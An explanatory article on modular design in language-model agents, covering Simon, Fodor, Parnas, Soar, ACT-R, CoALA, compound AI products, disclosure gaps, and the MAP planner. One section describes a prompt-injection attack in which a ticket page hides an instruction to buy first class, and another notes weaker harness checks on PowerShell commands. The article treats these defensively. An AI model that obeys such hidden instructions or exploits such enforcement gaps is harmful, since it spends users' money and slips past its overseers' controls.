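# Modular cognition in AI agents and the products built on it

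## From theories of the mind to language-model agents

Modular cognition, in artificial intelligence, means building a system from parts that each do one cognitive job, such as planning, remembering, choosing a tool or checking a result. These parts, called modules, exchange information only through interfaces, which fix what may pass between them and in what form. Designers now apply the idea to agents built on language models, and companies sell products designed this way. Supporters claim that dividing the work makes an agent more reliable and easier for people to oversee. The reasoning behind both claims is decades older than language models.

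### A language model in a loop

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Given the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, written P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎). Software draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's context is the text it receives as input when producing its next output. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao et al., 2023) describes such a model as stateless because it retains nothing between calls.

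A language model can write about trains, but it needs ordinary software around it to book a ticket. This software, called the harness, gives the model a list of tools and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format (a tool call), the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context.

Suppose a traveller asks for a return ticket from Leeds to London, out on Friday morning and back on Sunday, for no more than £120. The harness puts the request into the context with descriptions of two tools, one for searching for trains and one for booking them. The model's first output is a search for Friday trains. The harness runs the search and appends the results, a 07:15 at £82 and an 08:45 at £54. It then calls the model again with the longer context. This time the output is a search for Sunday trains, which finds a 16:00 at £71 and an 18:30 at £49.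 On the third call, the model adds up the fares and requests a booking for the 08:45 and the 18:30, which cost £103 together. The harness makes the booking and appends a reference number. The fourth output is a message to the traveller with no tool call, so the harness stops. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop like this, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results until the task ends. The trace of the run is the stored record of its messages, calls and results.

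Nothing in this loop enforces the £120 limit. It is only a phrase in the context, and the booking stays within it only if the model's output takes it into account correctly. A designer could add a very small module, a few lines of code that sum the fares before any booking and reject a total above the limit. A more ambitious designer might use one model to plan the journey and another to book it, but it is much less obvious that this split helps.

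### Watchmakers, illusions and an index program

The best-known argument for building things from parts comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. In it, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep interrupting them with phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), but an interruption destroys only the one he is working on.

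Let the chance of an interruption be 1 in 100 for each part added. Tempus finishes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million attempts, while Hora finishes any one assembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, about nine times in ten. An interruption costs Tempus the work on about 100 parts and Hora the work on about five. Simon multiplied the three ratios:

(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4,000

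This shortcut gives Tempus about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora, but leaves out the time Hora spends on assemblies that nobody interrupts. Tempus picks up about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is closer to 2,000. Simon warned against taking the number seriously. His point was that assembly time depends on stable intermediate forms, and he thought the same held for evolution and problem solving. For example, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each takes fifty billion billion tries on average to open blindly, but only 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting.

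The safecracker example matters more for agents than the watchmaker example. Hora saves work because a finished subassembly stays finished, and the safecracker saves work because he hears a click as soon as a dial is right. An agent gets no such signal from a completed search or a half-written plan unless something checks it, and any unnoticed mistake carries over into everything built on it.

Simon also described where to divide a system. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. Simon gave the example of a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Some hours after a disturbance, the cubicles within a room have nearly the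 same temperature, though the rooms still differ. Days later the temperature is even throughout the building, and until then one thermometer per room describes it well enough. The train booking is also nearly decomposable, because the searches for Friday and Sunday are linked only by an aggregate, the total fare. But two modules that each picked the best train without knowing the other's price could easily make the total too high, for example by choosing the 08:45 and the 16:00, which come to £125.

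The idea of separate mental faculties goes back much further in psychology. The anatomist Franz Joseph Gall proposed separate faculties for music and mathematics, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Modularity*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea its modern form in 1983, with nine marks of a mental module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised 2025) lists them as domain specificity, mandatory operation, limited central accessibility, fast processing, informational encapsulation, shallow outputs, fixed neural architecture, characteristic breakdown patterns, and a characteristic pace and sequence of development. A system counts as a module if it has most of these marks to an appreciable degree, though some matter more than others.

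Domain specificity means that the system answers a narrow range of questions, such as whose face this is or how a sentence parses. Encapsulation, which Fodor treated as more or less essential, means that while the system works it can use only its inputs and its own private store, not anything else the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads turned opposite ways look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Limited accessibility means that the rest of the mind receives the system's result but not the intermediate steps. The fare-summing code in the booking agent is encapsulated because it receives only two prices and a limit, so misleading text on a ticket seller's page can't reach it.

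Fodor applied all this only to perception and language. He held that central systems, which settle beliefs and decide what to do, are not modular. Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers later argued that reasoning and planning are modular too, though under a looser definition of modularity. Jesse Prinz doubted that even perception is modular, and some of the evidence is hard for Fodor's theory to explain. People who see one flash accompanied by two beeps report two flashes, and no single specialised system plausibly accounts for that. Fodor's theory also doesn't support making planning a module in an agent, because a decision such as which train to take may depend on anything the traveller has ever mentioned.

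Software engineers arrived at modules differently. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) expected three benefits: separate groups could work with little communication, one module could change drastically without the others changing, and a person could study the system one module at a time. He argued that whether a design delivers these benefits depends on how it divides the program into modules. His example was a program that takes lines of text, forms every version of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. The usual design has a module for each processing step (input, shifting, alphabetising, output), and these modules share a format for storing text. In Parnas's alternative, only one module handles the storage format, and the others get characters through it. If the programmer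 later changes how the text is stored, the usual design needs changes in every module, while the alternative needs them in only one.

David Parnas's rule was that each module should hide a design decision from the rest, preferably one that is difficult or likely to change. He called it "almost always incorrect" to begin from a flowchart. A system divided his way could run more slowly if implemented carelessly, because control passes between modules so often, and he admitted that he was judging subjectively when he called it easier to understand. His advice fits poorly with agents whose modules are a planner, an executor and a checker, since those are the steps of a flowchart. A module that hides which ticket seller the agent deals with is closer to his rule.

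### Soar and ACT-R

Simon's colleague Allen Newell wanted a theory of how the parts of a mind work together. That goal led to programs called cognitive architectures, which are fixed arrangements of memory, decision and action components meant to produce intelligent behaviour. The classic ones run on production rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action. Newell and Simon gave the example of a thermostat, which turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off.

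Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s, keeps the present situation and current goals in working memory. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes how it acts. Rules in procedural memory fire in parallel when their conditions match working memory, proposing and evaluating possible actions, called operators. Soar then selects one operator, and further rules carry it out by changing working memory or sending a command to the outside world. If the rules do not settle on one operator, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a substate, where it uses the same cycle to decide what to choose. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) explains that a mechanism called chunking then turns the reasoning that resolved the impasse into a new rule, which is available immediately. Today's Soar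 also has separate long-term memories for facts (semantic memory) and past experiences (episodic memory), whereas Newell originally assumed a single long-term memory containing only production rules.

ACT-R has a different main purpose, to model human behaviour. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes separate modules for vision, for controlling the hands, for retrieving facts and for keeping track of goals. Each has a buffer that holds one item at a time. A central production system reads only these buffers, an arrangement the paper explicitly links to Fodor's encapsulation, and fires one rule per cycle of about 50 milliseconds. The modules run in parallel while the central system works serially, which yields testable predictions. In one experiment, trained participants took 279 milliseconds to answer a visual task and 445 to answer a tone task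 when doing each alone, and 283 and 456 when doing both at once. An ACT-R model reproduced this near-absence of interference because the two tasks needed the central system at different moments.

Soar and ACT-R separate memory from action selection, and both of these from perception and movement, but neither has a planner. Laird states that planning, language and reflection have no modules of their own and arise from long sequences of the basic cycle. Both programs remain in use. *Toward an Integrated Cognitive–Ergonomic Architecture for Human–Machine Interaction* (2026), for instance, discusses them as models of skill in welding. Sumers and colleagues say the two became less popular in AI at large because they work only in domains that logical statements can describe and because they require people to write many rules.

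### CoALA

Language models ease both difficulties, since they take any text as input and learn regularities from data. Sumers and colleagues base their framework, CoALA, on an analogy between language models and production systems. A production rule rewrites a string X as X followed by Y. Given X, a language model assigns a probability P(Y | X) to each possible continuation Y, so one can regard it as a production system whose rules are learned and probabilistic. If the analogy holds, control structures built for production rules should also work for language models. However, a language model is harder to understand than a set of readable rules, because nobody can directly interpret its billions of parameters.

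CoALA describes an agent by its memory, actions and decision-making. Working memory is a data structure that persists across model calls, and the harness builds each call's context from part of it. Of the three long-term stores, episodic memory holds the agent's past experience, semantic memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds know-how, partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code. External actions affect the world outside the agent. Internal actions affect its memories. Retrieval reads from a long-term store, reasoning uses the model to update working memory, and learning writes to a long-term store. A slightly extended version of the booking agent fits this framework as follows.

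| CoALA component | In the train-booking agent |
|---|---|
| Working memory | The request, the £120 limit, the fares found so far |
| Episodic memory | Earlier trips, including a 07:15 departure that the traveller turned down |
| Semantic memory | Stations, fare rules, railcard discounts |
| Procedural memory | The model's weights; the code that searches, books and runs the loop |
| Retrieval | Loading the earlier trips |
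| Reasoning | Comparing pairs of trains with the limit |
| Learning | Storing this trip once it is over |
| External actions | Searching, booking, asking the traveller a question |

The decision loop has a planning stage and an execution stage. In planning, the agent proposes candidate actions, evaluates them and selects one. For example, it might propose pairing the 08:45 with either of two Sunday trains, reject the pair that costs £125 and select the one that costs £103. If it rejects every candidate, it proposes again. In execution, the agent carries out the selected action, the result enters working memory, and the loop restarts.

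Many agents leave most of this out. The plain loop that booked the Leeds train corresponds to ReAct, a 2022 design that reasons once before each action and has no long-term memory or evaluation stage. SayCan, a kitchen robot system from the same year, scores 551 fixed skills without any intermediate reasoning. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, uses all the kinds of action and saves each working program as a new skill.

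The framework also requires a designer to decide which memories an agent may read and which it may write to. For an imagined shopping assistant, Sumers and colleagues allow reading and writing in episodic memory but only reading in semantic and procedural memory, so the assistant can record a customer's purchases but cannot alter the stock list or its own code. They consider writing to procedural memory by far the riskiest kind of learning, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. The same permissions would suit the booking agent.

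CoALA borrows from Soar and ACT-R more loosely than the shared vocabulary suggests. It prescribes no chunking mechanism and no activation formulas (the numbers by which ACT-R ranks memories for retrieval), as *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) observes. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference on agent memory but criticizes it for giving facts and experiences the same update rules. CoALA names a store for each but leaves the designer to decide how their updates should differ. For example, a railcard discount should stand until a newer one replaces it, while a traveller's bad mood about one early departure should probably fade.

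Sumers and colleagues recommend that agents be "structured and modular", mostly because shared components make systems easier to compare, test and reuse. Their framework is not evidence that modular agents work better. The closest thing to a test among their cases is Voyager, which explored more and got further in the game than versions without its skill library, but that result covers only one kind of memory in one game. They also questioned how long the components would be needed, suggesting that a longer context could make long-term memory less important and that a sufficiently strong model might carry out the whole cycle of proposing, evaluating and choosing actions internally.

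## What counts as a module, and what companies call it

If a model does all its planning and evaluating internally, as Sumers and colleagues thought possible, it is hard to say whether the agent has a separate planner and evaluator or just one model that does both jobs. Company labels don't help much, since one vendor may call two prompts a team of agents while another sells several networks as one model. Five tests make companies' claims easier to compare.

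### Five tests and five hard cases

- Function: the part does a job that a person can name and that the other parts don't do.
- Context: the part works from its own input, which leaves out at least some of what the other parts can see.
- Weights: the part has its own learned numbers, so a developer could retrain it without changing the others.
- Permissions: the part can use only certain tools or data, and software outside the model blocks the rest.
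- Enforced interface: software controls what passes into and out of the part, and in what form.

A part counts as a module only if it has its own function and an enforced interface. The other tests show how separate it is. A part with its own context is encapsulated in roughly Fodor's sense. CoALA's rules about which memories an agent may read or write are permissions.

| Case | Function | Context | Weights | Permissions | Enforced interface |
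|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model told to play planner and critic in one conversation | By instruction only | No | No | No | No |
| Two calls to one model with different contexts | Yes, if their jobs differ | Yes | No | Only if the harness gives them different tools | Yes, if the harness controls what passes between them |
| A calculator | Yes | Yes | Has none | Yes | Yes |
| The experts in a mixture-of-experts network | Often none that a person could name | No | Yes | No | Fixed format, but nothing readable to check |
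| A plan in a reasoning model's chain of thought | Loosely | No | No | No | No |

In the planner-and-critic case, the harness might tell the booking model to plan the Leeds trip and then, later in the same conversation, to criticise the plan. The critic's turn comes from the same weights, with all the planner's text in view and the same power to book. Moving the critic into a separate agent would not help by itself. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) contains a short proof of this for workflows whose agents all run on one model b. At step t the harness picks an agent i, and the model writes that agent's message from the agent's instructions pᵢ and the history so far:

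mₜ ~ b(· | pᵢ, hₜ₋₁)

If a single conversation receives the same instructions and history as an agent in a multi-agent system, its next message has the same distribution as the agent's. The updated history therefore also has the same distribution in both versions, and this holds at every step until the run ends. The proof assumes that tools always return the same result for the same input, that the choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history and tool results, and that both versions pick tokens by a fixed rule or share their random draws.

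The same paper's experiments cover coding, mathematics, question answering, shopping and travel planning, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini. A single conversation performed about as well as the separate agents and cost less, because it could reuse stored computation for text it had already processed. If three successive steps have histories of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, separate agents process 6,000 tokens of input and a single conversation processes 3,000.

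The proof no longer applies once the harness hides part of the history from one of the agents, so that their calls have different contexts. For example, the harness can send the critic only the traveller's request and the proposed trains, leaving out the planner's reasons for preferring them. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) represents a component as Y = f(X; Θ), where X is the input, Y the output and Θ the parameters, which include the text of the prompt as well as the weights. Two calls to one model can therefore be two components if their prompts differ.

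The calculator passes every test that applies to it. It receives an expression, returns a number and can't book anything. It has no learned weights, but that doesn't disqualify it as a module. Many agents instead do arithmetic by running Python code, a much less limited tool that may also read files or contact websites unless the harness restricts it.

A mixture-of-experts network is nearly the opposite of the calculator. Some of its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a learned gate sends each token to a few of them. Each expert has its own weights, but the gate and the experts learn how to divide the work together during training, and the division may not match any job a person would recognise. An expert also has no tools of its own and no separate view of the task, because earlier layers have already mixed information from the rest of the context into the vector it receives.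 Using only a few experts per token saves computation, but a buyer can't learn anything about planners or checkers from the number of experts.

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, its chain of thought, before it answers. That text often contains a plan. Even a good plan comes from the same weights and sits in the same context as everything else, and the model can abandon it halfway without any software detecting the change. A designer could make the plan more like a module by having the harness extract it, compare its cost with the £120 limit and pass only the approved trains to a second model call.

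### Why separate weights matter less

Suppose a ticket seller's page contains a hidden instruction for any agent that reads it to buy a first-class ticket, an attack called prompt injection. One design uses two models from different companies, and both can read the page and make bookings. Another design calls a single model twice. The first call reads the page but has no booking tool, and the harness passes only times and prices to the second call, which makes the booking without receiving the hidden instruction. The one-model design fails the weights test, but it is safer against this attack because the call that reads the instruction can't buy anything, though it could still return a false price. Using different weights changes only how likely a model is to follow the instruction.

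Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, can separate functions without using separate weights. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has its own context window, instructions, tool access and permissions. The built-in Explore subagent searches a codebase and usually runs on the main conversation's model. It returns a summary, which keeps the search results out of the main context, and it has no access to the tools for writing and editing files. Explore passes the function, context and permissions tests but usually fails the weights test. It only partly passes the interface test, because the software restricts its output to a summary but the model chooses the wording. Misleading text in a file could still reach the main conversation if the summary repeated it.

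Small configuration choices can change these results. Anthropic notes that a subagent starts with a fresh conversation unless it is a fork, which continues the existing conversation and so fails the context test. A user can also replace the built-in Explore subagent with a different one of the same name, which may not have the same limits. One of Anthropic's sample code reviewers has no editing tool but can use a command line, through which it could change files unless another rule prevents it. Enforcement can also depend on the shell. When a subagent works in an isolated copy of a repository, Claude Code inspects the text of its Bash commands for attempts to use git outside that copy, but for PowerShell commands it checks only the working directory.

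Separate context may also improve a model's judgement of its own work, though the evidence is less clear. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears as their own earlier output than when they see it in a new context. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message and measured how often the model still reached the right result. The blind spot is the proportion of this success that disappears when the error appears to be the model's own:

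blind spot = 1 − P(correct | own error) / P(correct | user's error)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80 in 100 errors attributed to the user would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own answer. But adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so a new context isn't the only remedy. The planted errors also made the task easier than usual. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

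Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested something closer to ordinary use by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and having Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of planted errors found. In the original session, a single review scored 27.1% and a second review scored 21.7%. The difference between the fresh session and the single review was not statistically significant. The fresh session scored highest in only one of the three runs, and Song excluded one run of the single review because its records could not be verified. The experiment only weakly supports using fresh sessions in general, but it suggests that a second review in the same session isn't worth the money.

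If a model misses an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge, a second call to the same model will probably miss it too, even with a clean context, but a model with separate weights may catch it. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* provides little evidence on this point. In a pilot experiment, a workflow run on one model matched an automatically designed workflow that mixed GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but this was the only mixed workflow tested, and both of its models are small and now old.

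### The Berkeley definition

The broadest industry name for these systems is "compound AI system". According to *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), the term first appeared in a post on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab's blog, *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024). The post defines it as a system that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", such as several calls to models, retrievers (components that look up documents) or external tools, and contrasts it with an AI model on its own.

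One of their four reasons for building such systems was that design can raise performance more cheaply than training. In their hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of programming-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%. A system that draws many candidate programs from the same model and tests each one might reach 80%. The argument depends on having tests that identify a correct program, just as the click in Simon's safe signals a correct dial setting.

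Their second reason was that a trained model's knowledge is fixed, while a system can look up current information and restrict each user's answers to the files that user may open. The third was control. Developers can rarely guarantee that a neural network will avoid a given behaviour, but they can filter its outputs, add citations or check its facts automatically. The last was that applications have different budgets. Code suggestions need a cheap, fast model, while someone who wants a correct legal opinion might gladly pay for many model calls.

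The definition is very wide. The booking agent qualifies because it has a model and two tools. So does one of the article's examples. Google sampled 32 answers from its Gemini model for each question of a knowledge test and took the most common answer if enough of them agreed. That method scored 90.04%, against 83.7% for Gemini with a simpler method. The 32 samples all have the same function and the same weights, so the system is compound but has hardly any modules. Zaharia and colleagues noted that people also questioned Google's comparison of this result with a single call to GPT-4.

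Later writers have used the term both more loosely and more strictly. Lee and colleagues found that people in the field often use it interchangeably with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline". *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) requires explicit control logic to determine which component handles an input, what context that component receives and how the system combines the results. This requirement is much closer to the context and interface tests.

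The article also came from people with a commercial interest. It refers to "our colleagues at Databricks", a company that sells software for building such systems, and names two of the company's products. Its figures, that 60% of language-model applications used retrieval and 30% used chains of several steps, came from Databricks too. The article does warn that a combination such as a chatbot with a content filter can create security risks that neither part has alone.

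### Other names for similar designs

Most of the other names are narrower, but few of them show a buyer which tests a product passes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and classed 13 of them as workflow platforms for businesses. On a typical workflow platform, a customer arranges steps on a visual canvas and lets a model act within some of them. Ordinary software then controls the order of the steps, which makes the division fairly easy to see. A name like "reasoning engine" reveals much less about how a product is divided.

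The table gives one main user for each name and counts only the tests the general design clearly passes. A particular installation may pass more. The last column is about where the design came from.

| Name | Main example | What the company describes | Tests clearly passed | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound AI system | Databricks | Models, retrievers and tools working together | None from the name alone | Documented descent, for the term |
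| Agentic workflow | n8n | Steps on a canvas, some of them run by a model | Function, enforced interface | Open |
| Multi-agent system | Anthropic's Claude Research | A lead agent that gives parts of a search to subagents | Function, context | Open |
| Reasoning engine | Salesforce's Agentforce | A component that chooses the agent's next action | Function | Open |
| Constellation | Hippocratic AI | A main conversational model with specialist models supporting it | Function, weights | Open |
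| Unified system with a router | OpenAI's GPT-5 | A fast model, a reasoning model and a router between them | Function, weights | Open |
| System 1 and System 2 | Figure's Helix robot model | A slow model for understanding scenes and a fast one for movement | Function, weights | Stated inspiration |
| Harness | OpenAI's Codex | The software that runs a model and its tools | Function, enforced interface | Open |

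The harness is an unusual entry because it also makes other parts qualify as modules. A company can therefore change how modular its agent is by changing the harness, without changing the model.

GPT-5 shows how a product can lose an internal division and keep its name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, described "a unified system" in which a router sent each request to a fast model or a deeper reasoning model, and OpenAI already planned to merge the two. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) criticizes this presentation for making the meaning of "model" unclear by counting deployment software and safety mechanisms as part of the model. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of ChatGPT's free and Go plans to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

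By August 2026 users were choosing more for themselves. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider that lets Plus and Pro subscribers set how much thought goes into each response, and a Think button for free users. For free and Go users, OpenAI now lists a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as both the default and the model behind Think. One model with two settings has replaced the two models those users had in August 2025, so the arrangement no longer passes the weights test. Zaharia and colleagues had predicted that compound systems would remain the best approach even as models improved. Even without this division, ChatGPT as a whole is still compound by their definition because its models call tools.

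### Three meanings of "adopted"

The claim that industry has adopted modular cognition can mean three different things. In documented descent, a paper, a citation, shared code or the builders themselves connect a product to a particular research design. In stated inspiration, a weaker link, the company names an idea as a source but does not claim to have followed it in detail. In independent convergence, builders arrive at a similar design without taking it from the earlier one.

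FrugalGPT, a research system that Zaharia and colleagues described in 2024, learns from a small set of examples which model should handle each input. GPT-5's router has a similar job and learns from signals such as users switching models. This resemblance doesn't show whether OpenAI's engineers built on FrugalGPT, borrowed the general idea or simply faced the same problem of cost. Inferring adoption from a product's fit with a framework is just as risky, because ReAct and SayCan fit CoALA's vocabulary very well but are older than CoALA.

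The evidence that a company's products derive from published ideas is strongest for Databricks, whose staff helped write the article that defined "compound AI system". That evidence covers only the term and the general programme, so a given Databricks product may be based on something else. "System 1" and "System 2" are psychologists' names for fast, intuitive thought and slow, deliberate thought. A robot company that uses them is openly borrowing from psychology, but the names aren't evidence that its two networks work like anything in a human mind.

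The entries marked "open" resemble earlier research, which is compatible with all three meanings. Independent convergence is the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence that the builders did not take the idea from earlier work, and none of the eight names comes with such evidence. It is still quite plausible for the simplest designs, since any programmer who wants a model to use tools will probably write a loop like the booking agent's, even without a paper to follow.

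### What developers disclose

Outsiders can apply the five tests only where developers publish enough information. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. They used public sources and correspondence with the developers, and ran no experiments on the agents. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 (56%) were blank. The share of these fields left blank was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. A blank field means that they found no public information, and the developer may have done the work privately.

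The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 agents there was no information about outside testing. Many of the published results cover only the underlying model, not the agent built on it. This omission matters especially for modular designs, because contexts and permissions are part of the harness, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. In the AI Agent Index's main count, only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have their own safety documents, called system cards, though the same paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent gives the number as two. The index's *Further Details* page compares the four with the 13 agents that reached the highest levels of autonomy.

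Companies also vary in how much they disclose about the harness. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 products were fully closed, while the developers of the other seven, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, published their framework or harness code. Documents for nine agents described sandboxing, which confines an agent's actions to an isolated environment. Ten agents gave users detailed traces of their actions, and six showed only summarised reasoning.

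Almost all the agents relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a customer who buys a planner from one vendor and a checker from another may unknowingly be running the same model in both. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build agents from templates, supports only OpenAI's models and selects one automatically. Customers decide which actions need approval but can't inspect the underlying model's behavior, and HubSpot can't foresee every way they will use it. HubSpot reported that a security firm had tested Breeze for weaknesses but published neither the method nor the results.

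Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot's agent each had information in one. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry. Only 23% had replied at all by publication, and the developers of just four agents sent substantive comments.

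## Planning divided among specialised modules

Few companies publish enough about their agents for outsiders to test whether dividing the work helps, but researchers publish more. One of the best-documented modular designs is the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), which splits planning among six modules that all run on the same language model. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) reports MAP's algorithm, prompts and costs, and the effect of removing individual modules. A later version of the paper appeared in Nature Communications in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*.

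MAP grew out of a failure in earlier experiments, in which Momennejad and others described a set of connected rooms to language models and asked for a route. The models often proposed moving between rooms with no door between them, yet they could recognise the same step as impossible when asked about it separately. GPT-4 did much the same on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When it planned a whole solution at once, 30% of its moves were illegal, but it made no mistakes judging single moves in the run whose logs the researchers examined. They concluded that the model had the abilities planning needs but couldn't coordinate them, so they used ordinary code for the coordination.

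### Six modules and one puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or seven for three disks. Mondal and colleagues disguised the puzzle to stop GPT-4 from relying on solutions in its training data. In their version, the pegs are lists A, B and C, and the disks are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Only the last number in a list can move, and only to a list where it is larger than every number there. The number 0 therefore acts as the largest disk and 2 as the smallest.

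| Module | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | The current position and the final goal | A subgoal on the way to the goal |
| Actor | The position, the subgoal and any feedback from the Monitor | Two candidate moves |
| Monitor | The position and one candidate move | Whether the move is legal, and why |
| Predictor | The position and one move | The position after the move |
| Evaluator | A predicted position and the subgoal | An estimate of how many moves remain |
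| Orchestrator | A position and the subgoal or goal | Whether the two match |

MAP's six modules all share GPT-4's weights, but each has its own function and context, and code controls what passes between them. The proof that one conversation can imitate several agents therefore doesn't apply to MAP.

MAP plans as follows:

1. The TaskDecomposer sets a subgoal.
2. The Orchestrator compares the current position with the subgoal. If they match, MAP turns to the final goal.
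3. The Actor proposes two moves and the Monitor checks each one. An illegal move goes back to the Actor with an explanation, for up to ten rounds.
4. The Predictor works out the position after each approved move, and the Orchestrator checks whether that position meets the subgoal.
5. If it doesn't, steps 3 and 4 repeat from each predicted position, so that MAP looks two moves ahead.
6. The Evaluator estimates how far each of the resulting positions is from the subgoal. Code then picks the first move that leads to the best estimate.
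7. MAP adds that move to the plan and returns to step 2, until it reaches the goal or the plan has ten moves.

All of this happens on predicted positions. MAP makes no real move until the plan is finished.

Suppose all three numbers start in list A and must end up in list C. The number 0 has to reach C first, so the TaskDecomposer sets the subgoal of moving 1 and 2 to B. The only legal first moves are 2 to B and 2 to C. The Actor proposes both, the Monitor approves them, and the Predictor writes out the two new positions. The Actor then proposes two further moves from each position. The table shows a plausible set of these four moves, with the true distance from each final position to the subgoal.

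| First move | Second move | Resulting position | Moves left to the subgoal | Evaluator's rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to C | 1 to B | A: 0; B: 1; C: 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to C | 2 to B | A: 0, 1; B: 2; C: empty | 3 | 3 |
| 2 to B | 1 to C | A: 0; B: 2; C: 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 to B | 2 to C | A: 0, 1; B: empty; C: 2 | 2 | 4 |

The right first move is 2 to C, which can lead to a position one move short of the subgoal. But the Evaluator only estimates the number of moves remaining, using a rule of thumb that GPT-4 wrote. The rule adds up how far each number is from its proper place in a list, plus a penalty for each number in the wrong list. GPT-4 didn't specify the size of the penalty, and the table uses 1. Whatever the penalty, the rule gives both first moves the same best score, and MAP breaks ties at random. A module that applied the rule faithfully would therefore start with the wrong move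 half the time and need at least eight moves when seven would be enough.

The number of model calls for one move follows from the algorithm. With B branches and a search depth of two, MAP proposes moves from 1 + B positions. Each of those positions takes one Actor call and B calls each to the Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator. The Evaluator judges B² final positions, and the Orchestrator checks the chosen one:

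(1 + B)(1 + 3B) + B² + 1 = 3 × 7 + 4 + 1 = 26 for B = 2

A move planned this way takes three calls to the Actor, six each to the Monitor and Predictor, seven to the Orchestrator and four to the Evaluator, if the Monitor rejects nothing and no part of the search ends early. Mondal and colleagues measured an average of 149 calls per three-disk puzzle, about as many as five or six such moves would take. Their puzzles started from many positions, so some needed fewer than seven moves.

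### What MAP improved

The table compares MAP with GPT-4 given only the task, and with the strongest other method Mondal and colleagues tried on GPT-4. The other methods included worked examples, chain-of-thought prompting (worked examples with the reasoning spelled out), debate among several copies of the model, and tree of thought, an earlier search design with fewer modules.

| Task | GPT-4 alone (% solved) | Strongest rival (% solved) | MAP (% solved) |
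|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 50 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Route to the larger of two rewards | 54 | 91 | 100 |
| Shortest route, four steps | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| Route after a door is locked | 54 | 69 | 85 |
| Route after the rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| PlanBench Logistics | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| PlanBench Mystery Blocksworld | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |
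| StrategyQA | Not reported | 84.7 | 87.7 |

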